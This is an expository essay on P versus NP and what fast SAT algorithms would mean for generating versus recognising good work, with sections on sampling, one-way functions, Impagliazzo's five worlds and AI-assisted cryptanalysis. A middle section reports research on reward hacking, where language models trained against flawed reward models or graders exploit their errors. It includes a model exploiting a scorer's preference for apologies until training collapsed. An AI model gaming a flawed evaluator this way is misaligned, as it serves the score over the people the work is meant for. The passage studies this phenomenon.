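A fast algorithm for SAT would break codes, but it would also turn any fast program that recognises good work into one that produces it. Let D be a discriminator that runs in polynomial time and returns 1 to accept and 0 to reject. D might check proofs, or estimate whether a person wrote a page of text. The task is to find an n-bit string x with D(x) = 1.

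1. "Does D accept any string of n bits?" is a question in NP. An accepted string is its own witness, and D is the verifier.
2. Cook's construction turns the question into a logical formula that describes D's run, with the bits of x as unknowns.
3. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether that formula is satisfiable.
4. If it is, the machine fixes the bits of x one at a time, by the method that solved F in four questions.

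Finding a page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, takes at most 24,001 questions. The search either produces a page that D accepts or shows that D rejects every page of that length. If D also reads a prompt alongside the page, the machine finds an acceptable response to that prompt.

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) calls a world with P = NP "Algorithmica". Programmers there would only have to describe the output they wanted, and a compiler would find it. He illustrates this with a schoolteacher, Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with a problem he can't solve. Grouse must be able to show the class an answer afterwards, so the problem needs a solution that is easy to check. In Algorithmica, Gauss could use the method for checking answers to find one.

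### Gödel's letter and Aaronson's Mozart

The idea is older than the definitions of P and NP. In a March 1956 letter, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel asked how many steps a machine needs to tell whether a logical formula has a proof of n symbols. He wrote φ(n) for the number of steps the best possible machine needs on the hardest formula.

Here D is a proof checker. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, the number of strings of 1,000 symbols has 1,699 digits, so trying them all is hopeless. Gödel asked whether φ(n) might grow only in proportion to n or to n², which is a million when n is 1,000. If it did, he argued, machines could do all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions except choosing the axioms. A mathematician could pick a very large n, and if the machine found no proof, "there would be no point in thinking further about the problem." Gödel's machine only reports whether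 a proof exists, but fixing the symbols one at a time would produce the proof too.

Gödel, unlike most specialists today, thought such slow growth was entirely possible. Urquhart (2010) reports in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that the letter came to light only around 1989, long after Cook, Levin and Karp had founded the subject.

In his 2006 blog post *Reasons to believe*, Aaronson extended the idea from proofs to art. If P equalled NP, he wrote, "Everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart", and everyone who could follow an argument step by step would be Gauss. His third example was the investor Warren Buffett. He meant this as a reason to believe that P ≠ NP, since the world doesn't look like that. When a reader asked whether finding cliques is as rich as creativity in general, Aaronson limited the claim to creative work that a computer can check quickly, and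 conceded that "Mozart is a tougher sell than Gauss and Buffett".

The remark doesn't assume that human creativity is beyond machines. *Zeilberger on why P differs from NP* (2006), another blog post, defends the argument but agrees that algorithms can emulate human creativity and will eventually surpass it. On this reading, creating something good takes much more effort than appreciating it, for both people and algorithms.

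### From one output to the right spread

A machine that always produced the same symphony would imitate Mozart poorly, even if every listener accepted it, because imitating him requires a whole range of outputs in the right proportions.

The formula F shows the difference. It has four solutions, and the search that fixes one variable at a time always finds the same one. Tossing a fair coin whenever both values of a variable are still possible gives more variety, but not in equal proportions:

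| Solution (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Fixed search | Fair coin at each open choice | Choices weighted by counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, false, false | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| false, false, true | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| false, true, false | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| false, true, true | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The last column uses the number of solutions on each side of a choice. One solution has x₁ true and three have it false, so the machine sets x₁ to true a quarter of the time. Counting solutions exactly may be much harder than finding one, as the permanent illustrates, but approximate counts are nearly enough. In *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution*, Valiant, Vazirani and Jerrum (1986) used approximate counts to sample witnesses almost uniformly in polynomial time, given random bits and an oracle for SAT. They needed a more powerful oracle to sample exactly uniformly.

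Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (1998), in *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle*, achieved exact uniformity with the SAT oracle alone. Their method uses a hash function, a quick rule that scatters strings among cells. Suppose a formula has about a billion solutions of 100 bits each. The method picks a random hash function with around 100,000 cells, so each cell receives roughly 10,000 solutions, and uses the oracle to check that no cell has 20,000 or more. It then chooses a cell at random, uses the oracle to list all the solutions in it, and draws a random number between 1 and 20,000. If the list has an entry at that position, the method outputs it. Otherwise it starts again.

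The extra blank numbers give every solution the same chance of coming up in a round, whereas drawing only from the numbers on the list would favour solutions in sparsely filled cells. About half the rounds produce a solution. If P = NP, an ordinary algorithm can replace the oracle, so the whole procedure runs in polynomial time.

People don't write all acceptable sentences equally often, so a uniform choice among accepted sentences still wouldn't sound like a person. If a program turns random seeds into text with the same frequencies as the source, the machine can sample seeds instead of sentences. To continue a story from its opening line, it would draw uniformly from the seeds that make the program begin with that line, then print what the program writes next. Each continuation would appear exactly as often as it follows that line in the source. Impagliazzo describes a similar use of approximate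 counting to estimate the probability of an event given observed facts. All this assumes we already have a program for the source, and finding one from examples is a separate problem.

### Fooling every discriminator of a given size

A more ambitious task is to find a generator whose output no discriminator up to some size can distinguish from the source. This task is not obviously in NP, because a witness would have to show that every discriminator up to that size fails. It belongs to the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP by allowing a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every" before a polynomial-time check. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm can replace the innermost quantifier, then the next one out, and so on, so every problem in the hierarchy can be solved in polynomial time.

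Impagliazzo shows how this works for designing the smallest circuit that computes a given function. One wrong output proves that a proposed circuit is faulty, so if P = NP, a fast algorithm can check whether a circuit is correct. That algorithm can serve as the verifier in a search for a small correct circuit.

The same two stages apply to imitation. For a given generator G, the machine must decide whether some discriminator of at most t gates has acceptance rates on G and on the source that differ by more than ε. Such a discriminator would be the witness, and approximate counting estimates its acceptance rates closely enough to check it. So if P = NP, a fast algorithm can decide whether one exists, and the machine can then search for a G that has none.

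Some such G always exists if it may be larger than the discriminators. For example, G can store 35,000 samples drawn from the source and output one of them at random. For any one discriminator, the chance that its acceptance rates on G and on the source differ by more than 0.1 is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁴ or less. At most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ discriminators, or about 10³⁰¹, can be described in 1,000 bits, so the chance that the rates differ this much for at least one of them is below 1%. A larger discriminator that stored the whole list of samples would usually distinguish G from the source immediately. P = NP would add the ability to find generators more compact than a list.

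### Recognition has to be a program

The argument needs D's code, because Cook's construction encodes it in the formula. A listener who can recognise a good symphony on hearing it does not supply any code. Someone who can only play candidates to the listener is like a person guessing a password, and P = NP would not reduce the number of guesses.

Wigderson (2009), in *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP*, argues that when people have enough reason to, they can often write a program that recognises what they can. His example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that produces far more data than anyone can store. Fewer than one collision in a million offers new information about the questions physicists are asking, so they had to write programs that decide almost instantly what to keep. Physicists could use existing theories to describe what an interesting collision might look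 like, but nobody has a comparable specification for a good sonata. Wigderson suggests that efficient checking also takes place in the arts, though he prefaces this with "Pushing our luck a bit".

Other tests are not computations. Wigderson mentions bridges and cancer drugs as designs that people can test, but testing a drug requires patients. Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity in December that an efficient algorithm for NP-complete problems would help cure diseases. To find a drug, the algorithm would need a program that predicts from a molecule's structure whether patients will recover. It would then find molecules that the program predicts will work, even if those predictions are wrong.

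### Searching a flawed discriminator

When nobody can write down what makes an answer good, developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Such a program makes mistakes, and a search for high scores can find them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs:

| Output | How often the generator produces it | True quality | Score |
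|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score looks useful because it ranks A above B and C is rare. If the machine generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the average true quality rises from 0.74 at n = 1 to 0.84 at n = 4, because the outputs usually include A but not C. At n = 100 it falls to 0.47, because C is likely to appear and always scores highest. A fast SAT algorithm would find C directly, however rare it was.

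Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found the same rise and fall in language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then generated n answers to each prompt, kept the one that a small model scored highest, and looked up its score from the large model. That score R followed the formula

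> R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selection has moved from the original answers, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The formula peaks at d = α/2β and then declines. Gao and colleagues fitted it to data with n up to 1,000 and used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

The pattern also appears when the judge is a modern language model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using the inexpensive GPT-4o mini to grade its answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded its answers to separate test questions. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.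 Claude is also an imperfect judge, but a constant bias could not make its score fall while GPT-4o mini's rose. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each training step reduced the drop on science questions to 16.4 points.

A reward model's errors are dangerous when they favour outputs that the search can reach. Other errors are harmless. For example, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that adds the same constant to every score still ranks all outputs correctly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a harmful case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model exploited this until training collapsed.

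The searches in these experiments are weak compared with what P = NP would allow. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers searches about 2¹⁶ candidates, while a search for an acceptable page would cover all 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. That larger search could find errors far too rare for any experiment to reveal.

Sampling instead of maximising could partly protect against the discriminator's mistakes. In the example with three outputs, a machine that accepts anything scoring at least 0.6 and samples accepted outputs in the generator's original proportions produces A 96% of the time. Its average quality is 0.88, which is better than the best result from picking the top score. Uniform sampling of seeds would make this possible even when acceptable outputs are extremely rare. But it only works while good outputs outnumber the discriminator's mistakes, and raising the threshold to 0.63 leaves only C.

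Computing power also can't supply missing information about what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a reward model trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers. In their mathematical model, the improvement over the original answers is at most

> σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the spread in the answers' quality and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound holds however much computation goes into the search. Doubling it requires raising M to roughly its fourth power, for example from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion. The proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's, so comparisons reveal nothing about answers outside the data. Real answers have more in common, which might allow faster progress. Still, in experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons,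 √log M fitted the peak improvement much better than M or √M did, though for the smallest reward model log M fitted about equally well.

### When polynomial time is too slow

P = NP would guarantee only a polynomial-time algorithm, which could still be too slow to use. Wigderson estimates that Andrew Wiles's 200-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem might fill 20,000 pages if every logical step were written out, and that a simple program could check it in a second. At 3,000 symbols a page, the full proof would be 60 million symbols long. If finding a proof of n symbols took n² steps, a computer doing a billion steps per second would need about six weeks to find this one. If it took n³ steps, the computer would need nearly seven million years. In his letter, Gödel considered only growth like n or n², and his conclusion about mathematicians is plausible at those rates.

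Problems higher in the polynomial hierarchy would take even longer to solve. If the SAT algorithm takes n² steps, using it as the verifier inside another search would take at least n⁴ steps. For a million symbols, that is at least 10²⁴ steps instead of 10¹². Finding a generator that fools many discriminators could therefore remain impractical even if finding a single accepted output became routine.

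A commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that we already know an algorithm that finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time if P = NP. The algorithm, Levin's 1973 search method, runs all possible programs in parallel, gives shorter ones more time, and checks their outputs. If the shortest fast SAT program is 1,000 bits long, Levin's method is slower than that program by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. So a proof of P = NP might not give us a better algorithm than this one.

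Lipton (2009), in *why believe that pnp is impossible*, distinguishes a usable P = NP from one with no practical use, which would leave encryption safe. An impractical algorithm might later be made practical, though. *Reasons to care* (2013), a blog post, considers an algorithm that solves SAT in n¹⁰⁰⁰ or 2¹⁰⁰⁰ · n steps. It calls such an algorithm extremely unlikely, but suggests that trying to improve it might justify a larger budget than the Large Hadron Collider's.

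### Stronger discriminators

A practical SAT algorithm would help discriminators as well as generators. The seed behind a pseudorandom string is a witness that the string is pseudorandom, so a discriminator could use the algorithm to find it quickly. Kabanets and Andrews (2011) give the general result in *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an input that produces any given output of a polynomial-time function.

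For text, the corresponding witness is a prompt and seed that make the model produce a given page. Finding one may be only weak evidence that the model wrote the page, because a language model that gives every word some chance can produce any page a person might write. A better discriminator would use approximate counting to estimate what share of the seeds lead to that page. If it also had a program that modelled the person's writing, it could compare the probabilities that the model and the person would produce the page. A difference between them would be evidence about who wrote it.

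This kind of discriminator needs more computation than the generator it examines. Suppose a generator takes a million steps to produce an output. A formula that describes its run has at least about a million symbols, so a SAT algorithm that takes n² steps needs around 10¹² steps to look for the seed. A machine could search for a new generator that fools discriminators of that size, but the search would take even more steps because it would have to account for their size. Another discriminator that runs for even longer could then examine the new generator. P = NP therefore guarantees a generator's success only against discriminators that take fewer steps than the generator and the search for it combined.

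Impagliazzo nevertheless concludes that in Algorithmica there would be "no way of telling different people or computers apart" from the information they send. He has in mind a mimic that has worked out a program equivalent to its target's behaviour. If the mimic and its target produce each output with the same probability, no discriminator can do better than chance, however much computation it uses. Secret passwords and codes wouldn't help, because an eavesdropper could work them out from a few messages, so proving one's identity would require a physical measurement. But if a mimic only approximates its target, a discriminator that can do more computation might still tell them apart.

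## If P differs from NP, must a machine fall short of its own judgement?

If P ≠ NP, a fast machine must fall short of its own judgement on some tasks, but not on all. Every fast program that searches for satisfying assignments must miss some that it could check in one pass, because a program that never missed one would decide SAT in polynomial time. Every such search program must also fail on infinitely many formulas, since a programmer could fix a finite number of failures by storing the answers in a table. But we still wouldn't know how common those formulas are, or whether anyone will ever need to solve one. Some discriminators would also remain easy to satisfy, such as one that accepts every page with an even number of words.

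We can even use a program to help find its own failures, as Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma showed in 2005. Their method starts from the claim that the program fails on some satisfiable formula of n symbols. A witness for this claim is such a formula together with a satisfying assignment, and a checker can confirm it by running the program. Cook's construction turns the claim into a new, longer formula, which we can give to the same program. If the claim is true, the program either finds a solution, which encodes a formula on which it fails, or finds none and so fails on the new formula.

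### Hard problems that are easy in practice

SAT solvers show how little a worst case can matter. Most use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). Given the formula F, a solver might guess that x₁ and x₂ are both true. The second clause then requires x₃ to be true, while the fourth requires it to be false. The two guesses therefore can't both be right, so the solver adds the clause (not x₁ or not x₂) and undoes its guess for x₂. With x₁ still true, the added clause makes x₂ false and the third clause then makes x₃ false, which completes a solution. A learned clause with two literals excludes a quarter of all assignments, even in a formula with a million variables.

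This works well on many of the huge formulas that engineers generate to check chips and software, though researchers only partly understand why. Other formulas are much harder for their size. One family states that pigeons can each have their own hole even though there is one fewer hole than pigeons. This is obviously impossible, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that refuting it with the kind of reasoning CDCL uses takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

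In 2022 Fortnow argued that the world was heading towards "Optiland", where people enjoy the benefits of P = NP without losing cryptography. By November 2026 he thought examples of real problems that still need P = NP were running out, and asked what P = NP would add besides breaking codes. Codes are the exception because their designers look for problems that are hard in nearly every instance.

### Worst case and average case

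A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast algorithm fails on some inputs. It is hard on average if every fast algorithm fails on a noticeable share of inputs drawn from some stated source. Impagliazzo requires the source to be a fast program that turns random bits into inputs, which excludes sources that somehow pick out only the hardest cases.

A problem is easy on average if some algorithm can solve as large a share of the inputs as its user wants in a reasonable time. The user supplies an input x and a tolerance δ. The algorithm never gives a wrong answer, but it may answer "don't know" on at most a fraction δ of the inputs. Its running time must be polynomial in the length of x and in 1/δ.

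A simpler definition would require the average running time to be polynomial, but that can be misleading. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on every input except for one in 2ⁿ, where it takes 2ⁿ steps. For n = 100, the average is about 101 steps. A second program that takes the square of the first one's time on each input averages about 10³⁰ steps. Levin's definition of average-case complexity, which is equivalent to the one with a tolerance, avoids this problem. Impagliazzo interprets it as a contest between someone who sets problems and someone who solves them. If a problem is easy on average, a setter who draws inputs at random needs a long time to find one that takes the solver a long time.

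### One-way functions

Cryptography needs functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Formally, a function f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm computes it and if, for every polynomial-time algorithm M and every fixed c,

> Pr[M, given f(x), finds some x′ with f(x′) = f(x)] < 1/nᶜ

once n is large enough. The probability covers a random n-bit x and any random choices M makes. M doesn't have to recover the original x, since any input with the same output will do.

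The standard candidate is multiplication of two large primes of equal length. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives a 270-digit number and its two 135-digit prime factors, which Weis found with the AI model Claude in September 2026. Multiplying the factors by the school method takes 18,225 single-digit products, which a computer does instantly. The last three digits can be checked by hand, since the factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and the large number ends in 391.

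Finding the factors took far more work. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis used idle graphics processors to set the second factoring record in 16 days. Ordinary computers still cannot feasibly factor the 2,048-bit numbers that protect real systems.

Nobody has proved that multiplication or any other function is one-way. benwr (2026), in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, stresses that the only evidence is that nobody has found a fast way to invert certain functions. Since P = NP would make every function that is fast to compute easy to invert, a proof that one-way functions exist would also prove P ≠ NP. Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP would in turn imply that one-way functions exist.

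### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Algorithmica is one of five worlds in Impagliazzo's 1995 paper, any of which might be ours. They differ in what Gauss's teacher Grouse can do:

| World | Do hard problems exist? | Are they easy to generate? | Can the setter know a solution? | Can strangers agree on a secret in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | No | No | No | No |
| Heuristica | Yes | No | No | No |
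| Pessiland | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minicrypt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cryptomania | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In **Algorithmica**, a machine can produce whatever it can recognise, within the limits of polynomial time.

In **Heuristica**, P ≠ NP but every NP problem is easy on average. A machine could still produce acceptable work for almost any prompt from a source that a fast program can simulate. Grouse might need a week to think up a problem that Gauss couldn't solve in a day. But solving times can grow quickly when each problem builds on the solution to the last. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as all the work that led to it. If the first problem took a minute to think up, it takes two minutes to solve, the second takes six and the third takes 18. The twentieth takes more than 4,000 years. In Algorithmica, the time would not depend on how the problem was found.

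The two-stage search for a generator that fools every discriminator of a given size could also fail in Heuristica. The machine could check most generators correctly, but it is searching for an exceptional one, and its checks might fail on exactly the exceptional ones. Impagliazzo makes the same point about designing the smallest possible circuit.

In **Pessiland**, hard problems are easy to generate but one-way functions don't exist. A machine might be unable to answer ordinary questions even though it could recognise a good answer. Nobody could set a hard question while knowing its answer, so Grouse could stump Gauss only with problems that Grouse couldn't solve either. If a program turned random bits into puzzles with solutions, a solver could work backwards from a puzzle to random bits that produce it, run the program on them, and read off a solution. Impagliazzo considers this the worst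 of the five worlds because it has neither general methods for solving problems nor useful cryptography. It would still have some benefits, such as near-optimal data compression and a general way to learn to predict an unknown program.

In **Minicrypt**, one-way functions exist. Grouse can pick x, compute f(x), and ask Gauss to find an input that produces f(x). Two people who already share a short secret can communicate privately, but strangers can't agree on a secret over a public channel.

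In **Cryptomania**, Grouse and a favourite student could agree on a problem by talking in front of the whole class, and both would know the answer while Gauss would not. Public-key encryption also separates producing from judging in a new way, because anyone can produce an encrypted "yes" or "no", but only the holder of the private key can tell which is which.

P ≠ NP holds in four of these worlds, but they differ greatly in how often a machine would fall short of its own judgement. In Heuristica, this might hardly ever happen in practice. In Pessiland, Minicrypt and Cryptomania, it happens on problems that are easy to come by. Even then, it affects only some kinds of work, and a machine might have no trouble satisfying the particular discriminator it uses.

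### Why P ≠ NP doesn't yet give one-way functions

To derive one-way functions from P ≠ NP, a proof would have to rule out both Heuristica and Pessiland. Ruling out Heuristica means showing that if an NP problem is hard on some inputs, then some NP problem is hard on typical inputs.

Mathematicians can do this for the permanent, the counting problem in Valiant's conjecture. For example, the table with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4 has permanent 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Suppose a program computes permanents correctly for most tables, but perhaps not for this one. We can choose a random table, say with rows 1, 0 and 2, 1, and add it to the original once, twice and three times. The three new tables have permanents 20, 32 and 46. These lie on a quadratic curve, and extending it back to zero copies of the random table gives 3 × 20 − 3 × 32 + 46 = 10, the permanent of the original table.

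If the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a large prime, each new table on its own is completely random. Finding the permanent of an n × n table takes n + 1 of these new tables. A program that errs on fewer than one table in 3(n + 1) therefore gets them all right at least two thirds of the time, and repeating the procedure makes an error very unlikely. So if permanents are hard to compute for some tables, they are also hard to compute for a noticeable share of random ones.

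Nobody has found a similar method for an NP-complete problem. In 2006, Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan published a result that explains part of the difficulty. They considered methods that, like the one for permanents, choose all their questions in advance and put them to a program that solves an NP problem on average. If such a method worked for SAT, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level, so further alternations of "there is" and "for every" would add no power. Most complexity theorists think this very unlikely.

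This is because the method would provide a way to prove formulas unsatisfiable. In a simplified version, suppose the method asks 1,000 random-looking questions about a formula, and the checker knows in advance that the answer to about 30% of such questions is "yes". An untrusted but all-powerful prover answers them and gives a witness for each "yes". The prover can't fake a "yes", because it would have no witness. If it falsely answered "no" many times, it would supply noticeably fewer than 300 witnesses. The checker can therefore trust nearly all the answers and use them to confirm that the formula has no solution.

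The barrier doesn't cover methods that choose later questions based on earlier answers, or that examine the program's code. But Impagliazzo reports an oracle with which P ≠ NP even though some fast algorithm solves each NP problem on most inputs, so a proof that relativizes can't show that P ≠ NP makes some problem hard on most inputs either. Even a proof that ruled out Heuristica would leave Pessiland possible, where hard problems are common but nobody can generate one together with its solution.

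### When producing is easier than judging

A setter can often avoid a search by starting from the solution. A sudoku designer can fill in a grid and then erase digits. For SAT, the setter can choose a secret assignment, write random clauses, and throw away any that the assignment violates. The resulting formula is satisfiable however large it is, and the setter already has a solution, which researchers call a planted solution.

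Making such a puzzle hard takes more care. Of the eight ways to place "not" in a clause with three given variables, the secret assignment violates exactly one. In the other seven, each literal is true four times and false three times, so literals tend to agree with the secret assignment. If a variable appears 700 times, about 400 appearances will agree and 300 will disagree. Choosing the value that makes most of them true gives the variable's secret value more than 99.9% of the time. With only a dozen appearances, the majority is a much weaker hint. If one-way functions exist, so do puzzles with no such useful hint.

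One-way functions would also guarantee pseudorandom generators, since Johan Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby proved in a 1999 paper that one exists if and only if the other does. Here a polynomial-time generator with n-bit seeds is pseudorandom if every polynomial-time discriminator accepts its outputs and truly random strings at rates that differ by less than 1/nᶜ, for every fixed c and large enough n.

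One direction has a short proof, which shows that a generator that at least doubles the length of its seed is a one-way function. Suppose an algorithm could often recover a seed from an output. A discriminator could run this algorithm on any string and accept if the returned seed produced that string. It would often accept the generator's outputs but almost never accept a random string, since so few strings have a seed. A generator that stretches its seed less can be run repeatedly to stretch it further.

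The other direction is easiest to see when the one-way function f gives every n-bit input a different n-bit output. Pick a random x and a random subset of its positions, and use one extra bit to record whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. If x is 1011 and the subset is the second and third positions, they contain a single one, so the bit records "odd". Oded Goldreich and Levin proved in 1989 that no fast algorithm that sees only f(x) and the subset can predict this bit noticeably better than chance, because such an algorithm could be used to recover x. So f(x), the subset and the extra bit look like 2n + 1 random bits, although they were made from only 2n. Applying f repeatedly produces more bits. Other one-way functions may repeat some outputs and never produce others, so f(x) may not look random. Håstad and his colleagues used hash functions to even out these irregularities,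 which extends the result to every one-way function.

A machine with such a generator could write 1,000 strings, half from the generator and half from coin tosses, and label each one as it went. If it then lost the labels and the seeds, it could not restore the labels much better than by guessing. Unlike in a world where P = NP, this would be true even if the machine had far more time to judge the strings than it had to produce them. If one-way functions exist, a generator that takes n² steps can fool discriminators that take n¹⁰ steps, or any other fixed power, once the seeds are long enough.

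Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, notes that replacing random bits with pseudorandom ones must not detectably change the outcome of any task that uses them, since otherwise the task itself would serve as a discriminator. A program that turns random seeds into human-like text would therefore produce equally convincing text from pseudorandom seeds.

### Has AI weakened any candidate one-way function?

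AI systems weakened some candidate one-way functions in 2026, but no published result lets an ordinary computer invert one that is in wide use. The clearest example is HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST was considering. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in the underlying problem in about 60 hours of work. Recovering a key for the smallest version now takes about 2³⁸ operations instead of 2⁶⁴, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, and doubling the key size would restore the original security, but it would also make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it.

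Mythos also sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most common cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. That version applies seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. The attacker would still need encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so even the weakened cipher is safe in practice.

A more important result, published on 30 November, concerns learning with errors. Its one-way function takes a secret list of numbers and computes many weighted sums of them, adding a small random error to each. Without the errors, school algebra would recover the secret. Practical systems save space by using weights that follow a repeating pattern, and an Anthropic model found a way for a quantum computer to exploit that pattern. For one family of these problems, with patterns of length n, the new attack takes n^O(log n) steps. This quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial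 but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the formula gives 2⁶⁴ steps for n = 256, the length that NIST's standards use. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of independent cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The standards gain security by adding components while keeping n fixed, so the improved growth in n doesn't directly apply to them. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on widely used systems of this type, and no better quantum attack on versions without the pattern. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on patterned versions that use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These run on ordinary computers but are only slightly faster than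 exponential.

Under the formal definition, a function can still be one-way, even against quantum computers, if a quasi-polynomial attack on it exists. But Aaronson (2026) says in *Now It Can Be Told* that the patterned problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, because later work often reduces large constants. His standard seems the better way to judge a candidate, since the main evidence for the candidate was that nobody had found a much better attack.

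Factoring has fared better. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that social media claims that RSA had been broken were false. One likely source of the rumours was a set of AI-generated papers from Google. *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (BigGo Finance, 2026) explains that these papers proved the running time of the best known factoring method without unproven assumptions, but didn't give a faster method.

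There may be stronger unpublished results. On 2 December, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Zvi (2026) says in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the warnings came from unpublished findings at both OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers. Without details, outsiders can't tell whether those findings weaken a one-way function or only a particular system built on one.

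Losing one candidate doesn't show that one-way functions don't exist. Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any function is. In outline, it splits its input into parts, runs a different short program on each part for a limited time, and joins the outputs. As inputs get longer it includes more programs, so it eventually includes any given one-way function, and inverting the whole requires inverting that part. A fast way to invert Levin's function would therefore prove that one-way functions don't exist.

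The candidates also differ in how vulnerable they are to attack. In the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green argues that public-key systems depend on a handful of problems with convenient mathematical structure, which gives AI much to exploit. Ciphers such as AES are deliberately messy and therefore harder to break. If AI broke every public-key system but not these ciphers, the world would look like Minicrypt. Strangers could no longer agree on secrets in public, but machines could still produce puzzles they couldn't solve and strings they couldn't tell from random ones.

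## How hard is it to learn to imitate from examples?

An imitator that has a program for its target can run that program. Usually it has only examples, such as a person's old letters, and has to work out how to produce more of the same. How hard this can get depends on whether one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. If there are none, a fast machine can learn to imitate almost any source that a fast program could have produced. If they exist, a fast machine cannot learn to imitate some quite simple sources, however many examples it has time to read.

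### Producing outputs and scoring them

A machine can learn a source in two different senses, which Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994), in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, were careful to separate. It can learn a generator that matches the source's frequencies. Or it can learn an evaluator, which reads an output and returns the probability that the source produces it. To measure how far a learned copy B is from the source A, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

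> KL(A ‖ B) = Σ A(y) · log₂(A(y) / B(y)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. This is the average number of extra bits per output that someone wastes by compressing A's outputs with a code designed for B. If A tosses a fair coin and B's coin lands heads three times out of four, the waste is about 0.21 bits per toss.

Some sources are easy to copy but hard to score. Suppose a source tosses coins and feeds the results into "or" gates, each of which reads at most k coins and outputs 0 only if they all show 0. The learner sees the gates' outputs but not the coins. If a gate outputs 0 in an eighth of the examples, it must read three coins. If two such gates both output 0 in one example out of 32, they read five coins between them, so they share one. Kearns and colleagues showed that a learner can reconstruct all the wiring, and so copy the source exactly, by comparing small groups of gates,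 never more than six at a time when k is 4.

A machine that has learned to imitate a source may still be unable to work out how likely a given output is. Suppose the source flips six fair coins, each giving 0 or 1. It hides x₁, x₂ and x₃, shows z₁₂, z₁₃ and z₂₃, and also shows the result of "zᵢⱼ or xᵢ or xⱼ" for each pair. Consider the output in which z₁₂ and z₂₃ are 0, z₁₃ is 1 and all three "or" results are 1. The z coins land this way one time in eight. The "or" results are then all 1 exactly when (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) is true, which holds for five of the eight settings of x₁, x₂ and x₃. The probability is therefore 5/64, and calculating it required counting the solutions of a formula. For formulas of this kind with many variables, finding one solution is easy, because setting every variable to true always works, but counting all the solutions is as hard as computing a permanent.

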